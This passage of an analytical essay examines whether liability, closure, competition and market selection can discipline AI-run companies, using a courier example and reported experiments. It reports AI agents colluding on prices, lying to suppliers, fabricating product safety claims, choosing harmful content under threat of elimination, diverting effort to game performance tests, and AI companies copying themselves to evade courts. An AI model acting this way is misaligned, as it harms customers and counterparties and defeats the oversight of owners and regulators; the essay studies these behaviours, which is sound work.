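3. If agents hold and spend resources through A-corps, the manager's progress depends on its A-corp's property.
4. The manager will therefore share broad control only with AI systems that have the same goals, and A-corps whose managers misjudge this will fail.
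5. The surviving A-corps will each behave like a single agent with coherent goals, which provides thick identity.
6. Damages take away resources that such an A-corp needs for its goals, so it will take precautions to avoid paying them.

The purchasing experiment gives some support to the opening premise, but only for some models. The claim about resources is true of an agent with long-term aims. An agent told to maximise this quarter's deliveries needs the company's money only until the quarter ends, but a lawsuit may take years. The owner could also withdraw the money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that a sensible owner might let a successful AI manager spend some of the company's assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

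The third premise depends on state regulation, because an agent that could obtain computing power anonymously would not depend on any A-corp. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a public registry of each A-corp's owners and keys, and would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that act in public. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it, as banks check their customers. Arbel and colleagues do not think customers' caution would be enough, because it would not protect strangers such as the cyclist.

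Vaid's results raise a difficulty for the fourth premise. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a manager could trust exact copies of itself, provided its goals did not depend on being the one to achieve them. But Vaid's agents ran on the same model with the same instructions, and whether they cheated depended heavily on what they had read in the record. A copy that starts out sharing the manager's goals may therefore pick up a forbidden shortcut later. The manager would have to keep auditing its copies, which would bring back much of the cost of oversight, although software might do the auditing more cheaply than people.

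Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that penalties work through fear and pain, which AI systems lack, by saying that their argument concerns only behaviour. Even the bacterium *E. coli* changes direction in response to nutrients and toxins. This is a fair reply for penalties that an agent knows about and that obstruct its goal, but it does not show that a particular agent will notice a lawsuit that is two years away.

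A second group of critics fears that an AI would behave well only until it was powerful enough not to. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would keep the AI's wealth where courts could see and seize it, and would give the AI a lawful way to gain more. They add that other A-corps that profited from trade would have reason to resist one that turned on everyone else. They do not claim that this would solve the problem alone. Other critics worry that A-corps would end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds.

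Suppose that every premise holds. The A-corp that runs the delivery vans has $1 million, would gain $300,000 from the fraud, and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Its expected loss is only $200,000, so it falsifies the records. A manager that responds perfectly to incentives will break the law whenever the incentives favour it, so the A-corp makes deterrence possible but does not ensure that the penalty is large enough. Arbel and colleagues would start with limited liability, partly to encourage owners to adopt the form. But they would let courts hold the owners of an underfunded A-corp liable, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

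The threat of closure can add to the penalty. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that governments can dissolve the corporations they create, including those that AI systems run. A dissolved company loses its future business as well as its present assets. If its future business were worth $600,000 to the delivery A-corp, its expected loss would be 0.2 × $1,600,000 = $320,000, and it would obey. The threat of closure can therefore deter a company with good prospects when the loss of its present assets alone would not.

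### Companies that copy themselves

The threat of closure deters a company only if closure would really end its business. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argue that an AI-run company could keep its business going. In their scenario, reported in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), thousands of such companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. *Human Indignity* (2018) described a simpler version, in which a corporation sets up a second corporation to do something illegal and then cease to exist.

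In the delivery case, suppose the A-corp moves $900,000 to a sister company before the court rules. Like Anna and Betty, the two companies are separate legal persons with one purpose. The court can then seize only $100,000, so the expected loss from the fine falls to $20,000. The sister company can take over the customers and run the vans with a copy of the same agent, so dissolving the A-corp costs the group little of the $600,000 in future business.

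Arbel and colleagues recognised that AI systems might create many A-corps but doubted that they would, because each new company would need registration and capital, and splitting a business into many companies would make it harder to run. These obstacles would discourage setting up a separate company for every copy of an agent, but they are unlikely to discourage one extra company when the fraud is worth $300,000, unless the required capital is high. A registry showing that the same person owned both companies would be a stronger safeguard, because a court could then treat them as one. Creditors can also often undo a transfer made to cheat them. Arbel and colleagues urge courts to be quick to disregard the separation between companies that AI systems create to avoid claims. These remedies all need a court with power over the sister company. For companies that register abroad, Arbel and colleagues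 rely on controlling access to American markets and computing power.

Hoel and Aguirre expect evidence to be a problem as well. Guilt often depends on intent, and the evidence of an AI-run company's intent would be in reasoning logs that could run to billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find hard to read. The Delaware draft would make intent easier to establish by presuming that an AIC knew what its agent could work out. But investigators would still have to find the fraud, and harder searches mean a lower *p*. If the chance of detection fell from 20 to 10 per cent, even the human-run company's expected loss would drop from $600,000 to $300,000, which only equals the gain.

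Both sides want a public registry that connects AI agents to people, but they disagree about what those people should be responsible for. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over what it does and responsibility for it, which would bring the manager's $2 million back into the calculation. Arbel and colleagues accept that humans should answer for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If nobody could have prevented the harm, imprisoning a human for it would punish that person without changing the agent's decision.

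Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. In the worked case, someone who knew about the fraud and considered prison as bad as losing $2 million would want at least $400,000 to accept a 20 per cent chance of prison, which is more than the fraud is worth, but someone who did not know about the fraud might take the role for a modest salary.

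## Competition between firms as a check on AI decisions

An AI-run company can lose customers over bad decisions without anyone having to detect an offence, prove it and find assets to seize, as a fine would require. People whose parcels arrive late can switch couriers without knowing whether a person or an AI agent planned the routes. Competition has a good record of improving human management, but economists mostly attribute this to what managers stand to lose, and an AI manager may have nothing to lose.

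### How rivals discipline a human manager

In *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* (1997), Klaus Schmidt argues that competition makes managers work harder to cut costs, because it lowers profits and brings the company closer to a bankruptcy in which they would lose their jobs. He also found that more competition can make management worse, because a company that loses sales to rivals gains less from each cut in its unit cost. If better management saves 50 cents a parcel, it is worth $50,000 a year to a courier that delivers 100,000 parcels but only $20,000 to one that delivers 40,000, and the smaller courier's owner may decide not to pay for it.

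Oliver Hart's *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (1983) relies on costs that rise and fall together across an industry. If diesel becomes cheaper, a courier firm's manager whose owner expects a fixed profit could let waste absorb the saving. But owner-managed courier firms will expand and push down the price of delivery, so she has to cut waste to reach her profit target. The result depends on the manager caring about reaching the target and not about pay beyond it. David Scharfstein showed in 1988 that competition can increase waste if managers have other preferences. An owner can also compare his firm's results with those of its rivals. If cheaper diesel raises every rival's profit but not his, he learns something about his manager that he could not learn from his own accounts.

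An outside investor who thinks a listed company is badly run can buy its shares cheaply, replace the management and profit from the improvement. The threat of such a takeover gives managers who want to keep their jobs a reason to run the company well.

### Evidence from takeover laws, factories and hospitals

Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers harder by delaying a buyer's merger with its target, usually for several years. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, compares factories in the same place whose parent companies had different protection. This was possible because each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Protected managers paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. An earlier paper by Bertrand and Mullainathan had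 put the rise in wages at 1 to 2 per cent. Protected managers also closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. They seem to have used their new freedom to avoid difficult decisions rather than to expand their companies.

Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010), grouped the same companies by how much competition they faced. Return on assets fell by about 0.6 percentage points on average after the anti-takeover laws passed, but companies in competitive industries showed no significant fall. Wages and overheads rose only where competition was weak. Strong rivals apparently kept managers careful even when no buyer could threaten them. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan object that the laws changed little, because companies could already block hostile buyers with "poison pills", which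 dilute a buyer's stake. If so, both studies may have measured the effect of something other than takeover protection.

For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers telephone 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and score 18 management practices, such as how a plant tracked its output, from 1 to 5. The managers did not know they were being scored. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and where family firms had passed control to the eldest son, and these two factors accounted for about half of the worst-run firms. This correlation does not prove that competition improves management, because good management may also attract or drive out rivals. A later study of English public hospitals by Bloom, Van Reenen and two colleagues provided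 stronger evidence of causation. It relied on the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies they might lose, so some areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to management. One extra rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations.

The wage and overhead results suggest that incentives matter, because costs rose when managers felt safer. The factory and hospital scores could equally reflect bad managers being replaced. Whether the effect comes from incentives or from replacement matters much more to an owner who employs an AI agent than to one who employs people.

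### Threatening an AI agent with closure

Some AI agents change their behaviour when told that their survival depends on results. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post in a simulated market, where popular posts earned points. When the models were told that an agent that missed its target would be eliminated, all ten chose harmful memes, such as those with slurs or fabricated claims, more often. The share of harmful choices rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1's rose from 39 to 61 per cent.

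The threat did not make the agents better at the business. On the study's measure, return on investment fell for six of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's dropped from 351 to 55. In tournaments between agents, the ethical ones finished higher overall. The agents seem to have believed that offensive content would be profitable, and the pressure made them act on that belief from the first round. After moderators removed a harmful post, the rate of harmful choices stayed high in the following rounds.

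Such an agent may not be acting out of fear for itself. Sakib and colleagues reran the events with three models advising a client instead of investing for themselves, and harmful choices rose by another 9.1 points. An owner could therefore pass on competitive pressure through the agent's instructions, but the agent may be wrong about what customers reward.

Prices might restrain an agent without any threat of closure. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an agent that divides its computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the job. The agent values both the firm's profit and its test score. It diverts computing power until

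*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = score from one more unit of diversion

where *m* is the share of profit that the firm can expect to survive a loss common to all firms. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI to combine with workers, so they hire fewer people and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which draws agents back to it. But diversion also makes a common loss more likely. With a 20 per cent chance of losing half of output, *m* is 0.9, so useful work loses a tenth of its value to the agent while the test score keeps all of its own. This can leave the economy stuck with high diversion.

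Competition restrains an AI agent only if the agent cares about its firm's profit, which the model assumes. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied little diversion. Asking AI models how much AI models would divert is a weak test, and Pinter presents it as exploratory.

### Owners who can switch

Competition can still discipline a firm whose AI agent doesn't fear closure, provided the owner can replace the agent. If late parcels drive customers away, a courier firm's owner faces the threat of closure and can install another model within days, with no severance to pay and no loyal board to overcome. But he has to notice the decline, trace it to the agent and find a better one. Schmidt's point about volume also applies, since a courier with few parcels may not find a better model worth its price.

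Switching agents may also take more work than changing a subscription. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, describe how a company's decision rules can move from its formal systems into an agent's instructions, where nobody owns them, tests them or keeps versions of them. They call the resulting burden "rule debt". The delivery company's agent might hold the only record of which customers get credit and which bridges the tall vans must avoid. The company's owner would have to recover those rules before he could safely replace the agent.

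Takeover depends even less on fear, because the buyer installs a different system. But it requires owners who can sell against the manager's wishes. The dispersed shareholders of a listed company can do so, but the AIC in the Delaware draft has a single member, and nobody could buy it unless that member agreed to sell. A buyer also needs reason to believe that another model would do better, which usually comes from comparing the company with its rivals.

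### When every rival uses the same model

Write a courier's yearly cost as *C* = *s* + *w* + *u*, where *s* is cost that all couriers share, such as the price of diesel, *w* is waste caused by bad management decisions, and *u* is luck. The difference between two couriers is

*C*₁ − *C*₂ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂) + (*u*₁ − *u*₂)

An owner who can't tell whether bad management or expensive diesel is raising a courier company's costs can compare it with another courier, because the diesel price affects both and cancels out. If the same AI model with the same instructions runs both companies, the waste from bad management also cancels out, and any remaining difference is luck. Data on a thousand more couriers run this way would average out the luck, leaving a difference of zero.

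The average gap in waste between a firm and its rivals shrinks in proportion to the share of rivals that use the same model. Let *k* be that share, *w* the model's waste and *w*′ the waste at rivals that don't use it. The average gap is (1 − *k*)(*w* − *w*′). Suppose the model wastes $60,000 a year by sending out half-empty vans, while other managers waste $10,000. An owner whose rivals all use something else sees a gap of $50,000. If 80 per cent of them use his model, he sees a gap of $10,000, which a wet winter could hide. If all of them use it, he sees no gap.

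The threat of closure weakens for the same reason. If every courier wastes $60,000, the price of delivery will tend to cover it, and no courier fails for being worse than the rest. Hart's mechanism depends on a firm with lower costs pushing the price down. One newcomer with a different model would be enough, if it can enter the market. Owners can also test other models on past data without waiting for a rival to try them. Comparing firms that use the same model will still reveal differences in their instructions, but not an error they all share.

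In an experiment reported in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four AI agents each set the price of one firm's product for 200 rounds, without communicating. A unit cost 1.00 to make, and in Lee's model of demand the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. When Google's Gemini ran all four firms, they all opened at 3.00, far above even the monopoly price. In 4 of 20 such markets, they settled at that price.

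When all four firms charge 3.00, Lee's demand formula gives each a profit of about 0.034 a round, less than half the 0.082 it would make under ordinary competition. A firm that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.49, fourteen times as much. Each agent could see all four prices and its own profit, but the record contained no example of a firm earning more at another price. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. When two of the four firms ran on DeepSeek's model instead, none of the 20 markets ended up overpriced.

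### High prices without an agreement

Sellers collude when they hold prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting one another. Competition law generally prohibits this only if they have an agreement, but pricing software may be able to collude without one. As Lee recounts, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms raised prices together without communicating, and punished any rival that cut its price. Fish and colleagues then found high prices among agents based on GPT-4 that were instructed only to maximise long-run profit. Assad and colleagues found that at German petrol stations with a single local competitor, margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

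Lee tested what happens when sellers use different models, using the cheapest model from each of four developers at its lowest reasoning setting. The third column below shows the average share of a monopoly's extra profit that the firms captured, where zero means ordinary competitive profit.

| Models running the four firms | Average price | Extra monopoly profit captured | Markets near monopoly profit, of 20 |
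|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 17 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 16 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 5 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 4 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 19 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 5 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 3 |

GPT's prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level, and the firms made less money than they could have because so many customers stopped buying. The negative figure for GPT therefore does not mean that customers did well.

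Variety among models therefore protects customers only sometimes. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones, and Gemini with Claude was the most collusive pairing. Gemini tended to settle at a high price while its partners priced a few cents lower, so Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than its partners. An owner who switched to the most profitable model would often move to one that profits from a rival's high prices.

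Human cartels usually hold together because members expect retaliation if they cheat. Lee's agents mostly did not retaliate. After round 30, Gemini and Claude lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Prices stayed high because few agents tried to undercut, though a firm that dropped from the monopoly price to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Agents that reasoned more might discover that undercutting is profitable, or might learn to punish firms that do it.

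An owner's order not to collude may achieve little. Lee reports an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but external enforcement did.

### What wins customers

Even when sellers compete, customers reward what they can see. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win customers. The models wrote competing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, and another model, simulating customers, picked the pitches it preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches and, in one version of the method, on the simulated customers' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

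After training with comments, Llama won 55.9 per cent of contests against its untrained version. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Qwen barely gained any customers, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91 to 1.27 per cent. The largest change was in social media posts written to win readers, where the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Llama's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent in the same task, and it also won more readers.

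So competition for attention can encourage lying, but the effect on sales pitches was small and the effect on posts depended on the model. The trained Llama's pitches did persuade people, who preferred them in 520 of 925 cases when shown pairs of pitches. But the simulated customers never received the watch case, so they could not penalise the seller by returning it when they found it was plastic, or by refusing to buy again. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) looks to the operator of an online marketplace to penalise dishonest AI sellers through their reputations.

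Pressure in an agent's instructions can affect its behaviour more than training on sales does. In *The Missing Red Line* (2026), leading models told to sell made up safety information in 124 cases, such as the claim that a product was "clinically tested". Five models complied more often with harmful requests when the potential harm was more severe. A buyer can check what a watch case is made of in a minute but may never find out that a medicine was untested.

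### AI sellers in one market

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, puts several AI models in charge of vending machines at the same location. The models can email one another, trade and send money, and are scored only on their bank balance after a simulated year. In a July 2026 round, according to the technology site TechFeed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with $3,200. The models knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones.

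The models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Cartels usually break because a member cheats, which helps customers, but here the cheating initially saved them only one cent a bottle.

Two months later, none of the three newest models in the arena colluded in the four games that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it. But all three new models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told one supplier it was paying another $1.00 for a soda, although it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol, which also kept goods it had not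 paid for, won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for xAI's Grok 4.7.

The conduct of Claude models in a simulated market has improved with some releases and worsened with others. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 had returned to deceptive negotiation and that, when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one to start price collusion. The simulation rewarded money throughout, so these changes probably come more from how developers trained each model than from competition in the simulation.

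Results from models that each ran a vending machine alone give some idea of whether lying is profitable. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, made the most, averaging $15,515 a year, while GPT-6 Sol, which lied, made $14,428. After annual developer fees of $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol, Astra's lead would shrink from $1,087 to $381, which is less than the $1,074 margin of error on its result in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An owner who looked only at profit would therefore have no clear reason to choose either the honest model or the dishonest one.

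Skill probably matters more than either. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, and the best model earns roughly a quarter of that. Competition between owners should favour models that close this gap, whether or not they do so honestly.

### Whether customers will pay for human checks

Human review could survive competition if customers wanted it. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that some AI output is worth buying only if a responsible party can produce the evidence behind it, review it and sign it off. They call the means of doing this "accountability assets". A business will keep control of these assets when output is expensive to verify or when responsibility for it is hard to transfer. For example, it may use any AI tool to extract figures from invoices but keep control of the audit that relies on them. Buyers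 may then pay more for an adequate answer that someone can defend than for an excellent one without that backing. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate this with law, auditing, medicine and procurement, but have no data on what buyers pay.

The opposing argument is that review takes time and rivals won't wait. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to the companies that develop AI, whose leaders said in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects market forces to push firms to release models even when they know that serious harm is likely. This evidence is testimony about AI developers rather than a measurement of ordinary business, but the same pressure should exist wherever speed wins sales.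 In Lee's experiment, most markets that settled did so within 30 rounds. If a round lasted an hour, a manager who reviewed prices every Monday would usually find them already settled.

Both arguments can be right about different customers. Let *c* be the cost of having a person review a delivery plan, including the delay, *v* the extra amount that the customer will pay for a reviewed delivery, and *l* the liability that the company expects to avoid. A courier that wants profit keeps the review when

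*v* + *l* > *c*

Suppose that review costs a courier $1 a delivery. A hospital that receives vaccines might pay $3 more for a reviewed delivery, because it has to answer to its own patients. Someone who orders slippers pays nothing extra, and if review saves the courier only 20 cents in expected liability, the courier will skip it. It will do so even if review would have prevented $2 of expected harm to cyclists, because that harm is included in neither the extra amount the customer will pay (*v*) nor the liability saved (*l*).

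Competition then spreads the decision to other couriers. The first courier to drop the review can lower its price by up to 80 cents, and the others lose customers unless they follow. Once they have all dropped it, the lower price has used up the saving, their profits are roughly where they began, and cyclists face a greater danger. A rule requiring every courier to keep the review would cost them little, since they could all charge for it. Pinter finds a related result for the whole economy, where a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. More verification on its own does not necessarily do so, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and gives agents more reason to return to diversion.

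Even the hospital gets the review it pays for only if it can tell a real review from a signature. A reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen costs far less than one who reads it, and both can sign the same form. If buyers cannot tell them apart, competition favours the cheaper one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to publish how many decisions they changed after someone challenged them. Before paying the extra $3, a hospital could ask its courier for that number and for a few examples of shipments the reviewer had stopped.

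## Selection by survival

A courier company that pays people only to sign off decisions can charge less than one that pays them to check properly. But if the unchecked decisions are bad enough, they will cost the company more than it saves, and it will close even if nobody works out why. Selection by survival could therefore discipline an AI-run organisation even if its agent ignores penalties and its owner cannot judge the agent's work. Selection acts only on results, so it helps only if results reflect how well an organisation makes decisions.

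### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market can fill up with well-run firms even if no manager knows how to run one. A manager comparing two plans faces a range of possible outcomes for each, so she cannot simply pick the more profitable one. But firms that make a profit survive, whatever their managers were thinking, and firms that lose money disappear. Alchian compared them to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on random roads, when only one road has petrol stations. After a while, only the travellers who happened to take that road are still moving, and an observer could mistake their luck for foresight.

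In this account, firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, so imitation works like heredity. Innovation works like mutation, and some of it is accidental, as when a firm copies a rival badly and happens on something better. None of this requires a motive, so the argument applies to AI agents as well as to people.

Alchian also warned against inferring too much from survival. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A courier company may likewise have lasted a century by luck, and one cannot tell without knowing how many companies started. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome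 and lucky instead of the careful.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection helps to justify the assumption that firms maximise profits, because those that do not will tend to disappear. Alchian had claimed only that survivors do better than their actual rivals, as a runner can win a race "even if all the competitors loaf". If every courier used a mediocre AI agent, we would infer from Friedman's argument that the survivors decide well, but from Alchian's only that they decide better than the couriers that closed.

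### When the wrong firms survive

Sidney Winter objected that this argument lacked a mechanism. A profitable policy spreads only if the firms that happen on it stick to it and their profits make them grow. In a model he later built with Richard Nelson, firms reinvest their earnings, and the profit maximisers grow fastest and come to dominate. But the model holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology, as Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection*. Nelson and Winter also noted that a change in market conditions can change which policy is most profitable.

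In 2002 Blume and Easley showed that the result can fail because efficient firms, as they expand, change the prices that everyone faces, and with them the relative profits of different firms. The division of capital among firms may then never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. An AI routing agent could run into a similar problem if its shortcuts saved time while few couriers used them but caused traffic jams once most did.

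Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that when profits depend on luck, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The firms most likely to survive hold more cash than their owners would want. Survival might therefore favour AI managers that hoard money over those that serve their owners best.

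Markets can also select for accurate beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. If investors are equally patient, those with correct beliefs end up with the wealth, because the others keep betting on things that happen less often than they think.

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious crash is 2 per cent. Anna estimates this correctly, while Ben puts it at 1 per cent. They save at the same rate and bet in proportion to their beliefs. In a year without a crash, Anna's wealth falls by about 1 per cent relative to Ben's, because she spent more on protection. In a year with a crash, it doubles relative to his. Over fifty years with one crash, she gains about 22 per cent on him. The market rewards the accurate belief, but Ben looks like the better investor every year until the crash.

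Even this slow correction may fail in incomplete markets, where people cannot trade on some events. If optimists push the price of an asset too high, investors with correct beliefs may sensibly save less and spend more, and so lose their share of the wealth. Coury finds that selection in such markets can favour a range of beliefs, including some that never converge on the truth. Markets that bear on AI management are far from complete. For example, a courier's customers cannot buy a contract that pays out if the courier's AI agent has been neglecting the brakes on its vehicles.

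### Variation, copying, results and time

An equation from the geneticist George Price shows what selection needs. Let *q* be a courier's quality, measured here as the share of brake services it carries out on time, and let *g* be the factor by which its capital grows in a year. Let *d* be the change in its own quality during the year. If all averages are weighted by capital, the industry's average quality changes in a year by

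[Cov(*g*, *q*) + average of (*g* × *d*)] / average of *g*

where Cov(*g*, *q*), the covariance, is positive if couriers of higher quality grow faster.

Suppose that half the industry's capital belongs to couriers that carry out 90 per cent of services on time and grow by 12 per cent a year. The other half belongs to couriers that carry out 70 per cent on time and grow by 8 per cent. No courier's on-time rate changes, so *d* is zero. The covariance is 0.002 and average growth is 1.10, so average quality rises from 80 to 80.18 per cent in a year. After ten years it reaches 81.8 per cent.

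Each requirement corresponds to part of this calculation:

- **Variation.** If every courier uses the same agent with the same instructions, *q* is the same everywhere, the covariance is zero, and selection changes nothing.
- **Faithful copying.** If software updates made each courier's quality fall by 0.2 points a year, they would more than cancel the gain.
- **Results that track quality.** If couriers that skip services grow faster because they save money, the covariance is negative and selection makes the industry worse.
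- **Time.** A difference of four points in yearly growth, which is large, raises average quality by less than two points in a decade.

AI changes the second requirement in two opposite ways. A courier company can copy the procedures of a rival's human manager but not her judgement, whereas it can license the same AI model that a rival uses. But the model's developer can change it at any time. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to fix prices in Andon Labs' vending simulation probably came from its developer's training, which didn't require any vending business to close.

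### Which firms close and which executives go

*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied American factories that made nearly identical products, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread and block ice. Most factory data record only revenue, so a factory can look efficient just because it charges high prices. This study also had data on physical quantities, so it could separate efficiency from price. Efficient factories were more likely to survive, but differences in demand, such as having loyal or nearby customers, affected survival more. Selection therefore acted on profitability, which depends only partly on efficiency. An AI-run courier with a long hospital contract could outlast a more efficient rival in the same way.

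Selection also leaves much inefficiency in place. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a factory near the top of the productivity ranking makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. These industries had been competitive for decades, so bad managers may survive for a long time in a new industry of AI-run companies.

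Boards can remove a bad manager without waiting for the company to fail, but they also respond to luck. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) collected 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. They found that a fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the chance that a board would force its chief executive out, although a board judging ability would ignore troubles that hit the whole industry. Some of these dismissals may be justified, because hard times may reveal more about ability than good times do. But some executives probably lost their jobs over events they did not control.

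The owner of an AI-run company can make the same mistake, and can make it more often because an agent is cheap to replace. Suppose a good agent raises a courier company's expected yearly return to 2 percentage points above the industry average, while luck moves the actual return with a standard deviation of 15 points. If luck follows a bell curve, this agent will have a below-average year about 45 per cent of the time, and an agent 2 points worse than average will have one about 55 per cent of the time. An owner who replaces the agent after every below-average year will therefore dismiss the good one almost as often as the bad one.

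### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

A more patient owner could wait until the average result was clearly better than luck would produce. Statisticians often require a difference of at least two standard errors, where the standard error measures how far luck typically moves an average. For *n* independent yearly results, it is 15/√*n* points. The 2-point advantage therefore becomes detectable when

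2 ≥ 2 × 15/√*n*, or *n* ≥ 225.

One courier would need 225 years, but 225 couriers using the same agent would need only one year if their luck were independent. This is an advantage of AI over human management, because no human executive can run 225 comparable companies at once. But somebody has to collect the results and know which agent each company used.

The couriers' luck must also be independent, and a shared agent makes that less likely. Comparison with rivals cancels out the price of diesel, but not shocks that hit only the agent's users, such as an outage at its developer. If *N* couriers use the agent and the correlation between any two couriers' luck is *ρ*, the number of years required is

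225 × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*].

With 225 couriers and a correlation of only 0.1, reaching a finding would take about 23 years. Adding a million couriers would reduce that only to 22.5 years. By then the developer would have replaced the agent many times, so the finding would be about a product no longer sold.

Owners can avoid much of this wait by testing agents in simulations, where failures do little harm and the tester controls chance events. But a simulation reveals only the failures its designer included.

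### Reckless firms and shared models

Rare disasters are harder to select against than everyday waste. Suppose safe courier companies grow by 10 per cent a year. Reckless ones skip brake services and grow by 13 per cent, but each has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a crash that ruins it and injures outsiders. The two groups start with equal capital, and nobody restarts a ruined company.

If there are many reckless couriers and each faces ruin independently, their total capital grows by a factor of 1.13 × 0.98 = 1.1074 a year. After ten years, it has multiplied by 1.1074¹⁰ = 2.77, compared with 1.10¹⁰ = 2.59 for the safe couriers. The reckless couriers then hold 2.77/(2.77 + 2.59), or about 52 per cent, of the combined capital. Selection has removed about 18 per cent of them, but the survivors have grown fast enough to make up for the loss.

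Now suppose that one AI model runs all the reckless couriers, and its flaw ruins either all of them or none. The chance that they all survive ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If they do, their capital has multiplied by 1.13¹⁰ = 3.39, and they hold about 57 per cent.

| After ten years | Ruin strikes each courier independently | One model, one shared ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 100 reckless couriers | About 18 | None (82% chance) or all 100 (18%) |
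| Reckless share of capital | About 52% | About 57%, or nothing after a ruin |
| Evidence for an owner who is choosing an agent | Faster growth and a record of failures | Usually faster growth alone |

When reckless couriers fail independently, an insurer can count the failures and raise its premiums, and a cautious owner can see the risk that comes with the extra growth. That evidence is usually missing when they share a model, because they all fail at once. An owner who looked at ten years of results would probably conclude that the reckless model was better in every respect, and by switching to it he would make the eventual failure larger. The chance that the shared model has failed reaches 50 per cent after about 34 years. If it hasn't failed by then, the reckless couriers will hold about 71 per cent of the capital, even if no safe courier has copied them.

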